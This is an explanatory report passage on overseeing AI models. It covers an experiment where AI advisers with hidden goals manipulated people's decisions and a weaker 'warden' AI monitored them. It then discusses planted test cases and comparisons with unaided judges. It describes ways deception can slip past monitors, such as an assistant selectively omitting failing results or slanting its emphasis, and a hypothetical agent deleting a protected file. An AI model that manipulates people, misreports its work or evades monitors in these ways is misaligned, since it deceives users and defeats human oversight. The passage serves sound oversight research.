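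In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with an AI adviser: which of two candidates to hire, which files to let a coding agent open, which business strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of these decisions, chosen at random, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate, and in the other two it gave honest help. Half of the conditions included a warden, a second AI that ran on a weaker model than the adviser.

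The adviser with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden reduced the adviser's success rate by 45 percentage points in the investment decision, 39 in file access and 38 in the board pitch. In hiring, the reduction was only 19 points and not statistically significant.

The warden also interfered with honest advice, which succeeded 8.6 points less often. In hiring, it often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment decision, it sometimes treated an honest recommendation of the fund with the best expected return as suspicious. Losing some of the other "successes" did little harm, because people who refused an honest request for access to a folder usually offered to share the specific files instead.

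On these figures, a warden prevents more harm than it causes only when more than roughly 20% of advisers have a hidden goal (8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 0.20), assuming a successful manipulation and a lost piece of good advice are equally bad. If manipulation is ten times as bad, the threshold falls to about 2.4%. A company that mainly fears false acceptances could therefore justify a warden even if it thinks a slanted assistant is unlikely.

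Wachowiak and colleagues also simulated 14 scenarios with language models in place of people. The adviser's success rate fell from 34.7% without a warden to 13.5% with a weak one and 10.8% with one as capable as the adviser, so a weak warden provided most of the benefit. This is promising for oversight, where the assistant may be more capable than anything the company trusts to watch it. But the simulated people followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the simulations are better for comparing wardens than for predicting how much one would help a judge.

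### Who checks the warden?

The warden's instructions listed false urgency, guilt, false claims of authority, mounting pressure, and suspicious or inconsistent claims as signs to look for. Like any screen for manipulative language, it could miss an assistant that calmly reports three passes out of ten and omits the rest. To notice the omission, the warden would have to read the agent's transcript as well as the conversation, which would repeat the assistant's job. The weak result in hiring may reflect a similar difficulty, because selective emphasis on a candidate's strengths looks much like ordinary discussion.

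A warden that reads the transcript helps only if it catches faults the assistant missed. Suppose an assistant misses the fault in 20 of 100 unacceptable transcripts, and a warden catches 70% of faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, the warden will miss about six of the 20. If both run on the same model, it could miss nearly all of them. Using a model from another developer might reduce this overlap, but models trained on similar text can still miss the same faults. Training could also have biased the warden toward "acceptable", in which case its silence would give the judge unwarranted reassurance.

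The judge may also start deferring to the warden instead of the assistant. People in the experiment rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5, and the drop in how often honest advice succeeded suggests that some of them followed the warden when it was wrong. Wachowiak and colleagues don't know whether the warden's presence, its alerts or the content of its advice made the difference. In the simulations, wardens that explained their concerns reduced manipulation by 23 points more than wardens that could send only a fixed warning, and the same may be true with people.

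A company can measure this deference by recording the judge's verdict before and after the warden's note. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to study the pressure to conform when several AI systems give advice. If judges reverse their verdicts about as often after mistaken notes as after correct ones, they are following the warden without evaluating its notes.

### Planting cases with known answers

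A company can test whether any of these measures works by mixing transcripts whose correct verdict it already knows in with the ordinary ones and giving the judge a misleading report on them. Airports already test baggage screeners in a similar way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage, and screeners learn afterward whether they caught each one.

Medical researchers have used wrong AI advice in a similar way. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7%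 to 19.8%.

To test people who judge AI behavior, the company could take a transcript in which an agent deletes a protected file and write a report that leaves out the instruction to keep it. Other planted reports should accuse an agent that did nothing wrong. Some should be correct, because otherwise a judge could score perfectly by rejecting every report. The company can then calculate the judges' sensitivity and criterion to see whether a new rule has made them better at telling correct reports from false ones or only more likely to reject reports.

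The planted cases must look like the rest, and judges should know that some exist without knowing which. The company also has to correct any wrong verdicts on them before training on the data. If 20 judges each read 50 transcripts a week, including one planted case, they will complete 100 planted cases in five weeks. If they wrongly accept 20 of 100 unacceptable cases, their true error rate on such cases is probably between about 12% and 28%, which is precise enough to reveal a serious problem but not a small change.

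Planted cases can also give judges the feedback they otherwise lack. Such feedback may have helped people reject wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. To measure overreliance, the company also has to give the same transcripts to some judges without a report. If judges with the misleading report miss 65% of planted faults and those with no report miss 40%, the report accounts for the 25-point difference.

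A more basic limitation is that the company can plant only faults it has thought of. It writes the misleading reports itself, so planted cases test the judges but not the assistant. An assistant with a hidden aim might mislead the judges in ways that no planted report imitates.

### Comparing with unaided judges

The company can measure the real assistant's effect on real cases by sending a random share of transcripts to judges who work without it. The share has to be random because an assistant or manager who picked the cases might send these judges the easy ones. The unaided judges should also not be recent users of the assistant. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI system still made more errors after it was gone than people who had never used it. If the unaided judges have already learned to judge as the assistant does, comparing them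 with aided judges will understate its influence.

Suppose unaided judges accept 70% of transcripts, and the company wants to detect a rise to 80% among judges with the assistant. By convention, it might accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The number of cases it needs in each group is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.7 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2] / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 290

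The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and 80%. The terms in square brackets measure how much verdicts vary by chance, and the last term is the square of the change the company wants to detect. Detecting a change half as large takes many more cases, about 1,250 per group for a rise from 70% to 75%. If an unaided judge needs two hours for each transcript, even 290 verdicts take 580 hours.

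The formula also assumes that the verdicts are independent. If ten judges each provide 29 verdicts, one lenient judge can shift the group's result. Even a correlation of 0.05 between verdicts by the same judge would multiply the number of cases needed by 1 + 28 × 0.05 = 2.4, to about 700 cases from 24 judges in each group. The company can avoid most of this increase by having each judge work with the assistant on some randomly chosen transcripts and without it on others, but then habits learned from the assistant could affect the unaided verdicts.

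A rise from 70% to 80% would show that the assistant changes verdicts, but not that it makes them worse. The table shows three ways verdicts on 100 transcripts could change.

| | Acceptance rate | False acceptances | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **80 transcripts acceptable:** unaided | 70% | 0 | 10 |
| With the assistant | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| **70 transcripts acceptable:** unaided | 70% | 0 | 0 |
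| With the assistant | 80% | 10 | 0 |
| **70 transcripts acceptable:** unaided | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| With a different assistant | 70% | 10 | 10 |

The same rise in the acceptance rate can mean the assistant corrected ten false rejections or caused ten false acceptances. The last pair of rows shows that verdicts can also get much worse while the acceptance rate stays the same. To tell these cases apart, the company would need specialists to review a random sample from both groups, with plenty of time and without seeing the assistant or the earlier verdicts. The specialists could still miss a deleted log, and if both groups of judges missed it too, the comparison would show no problem.
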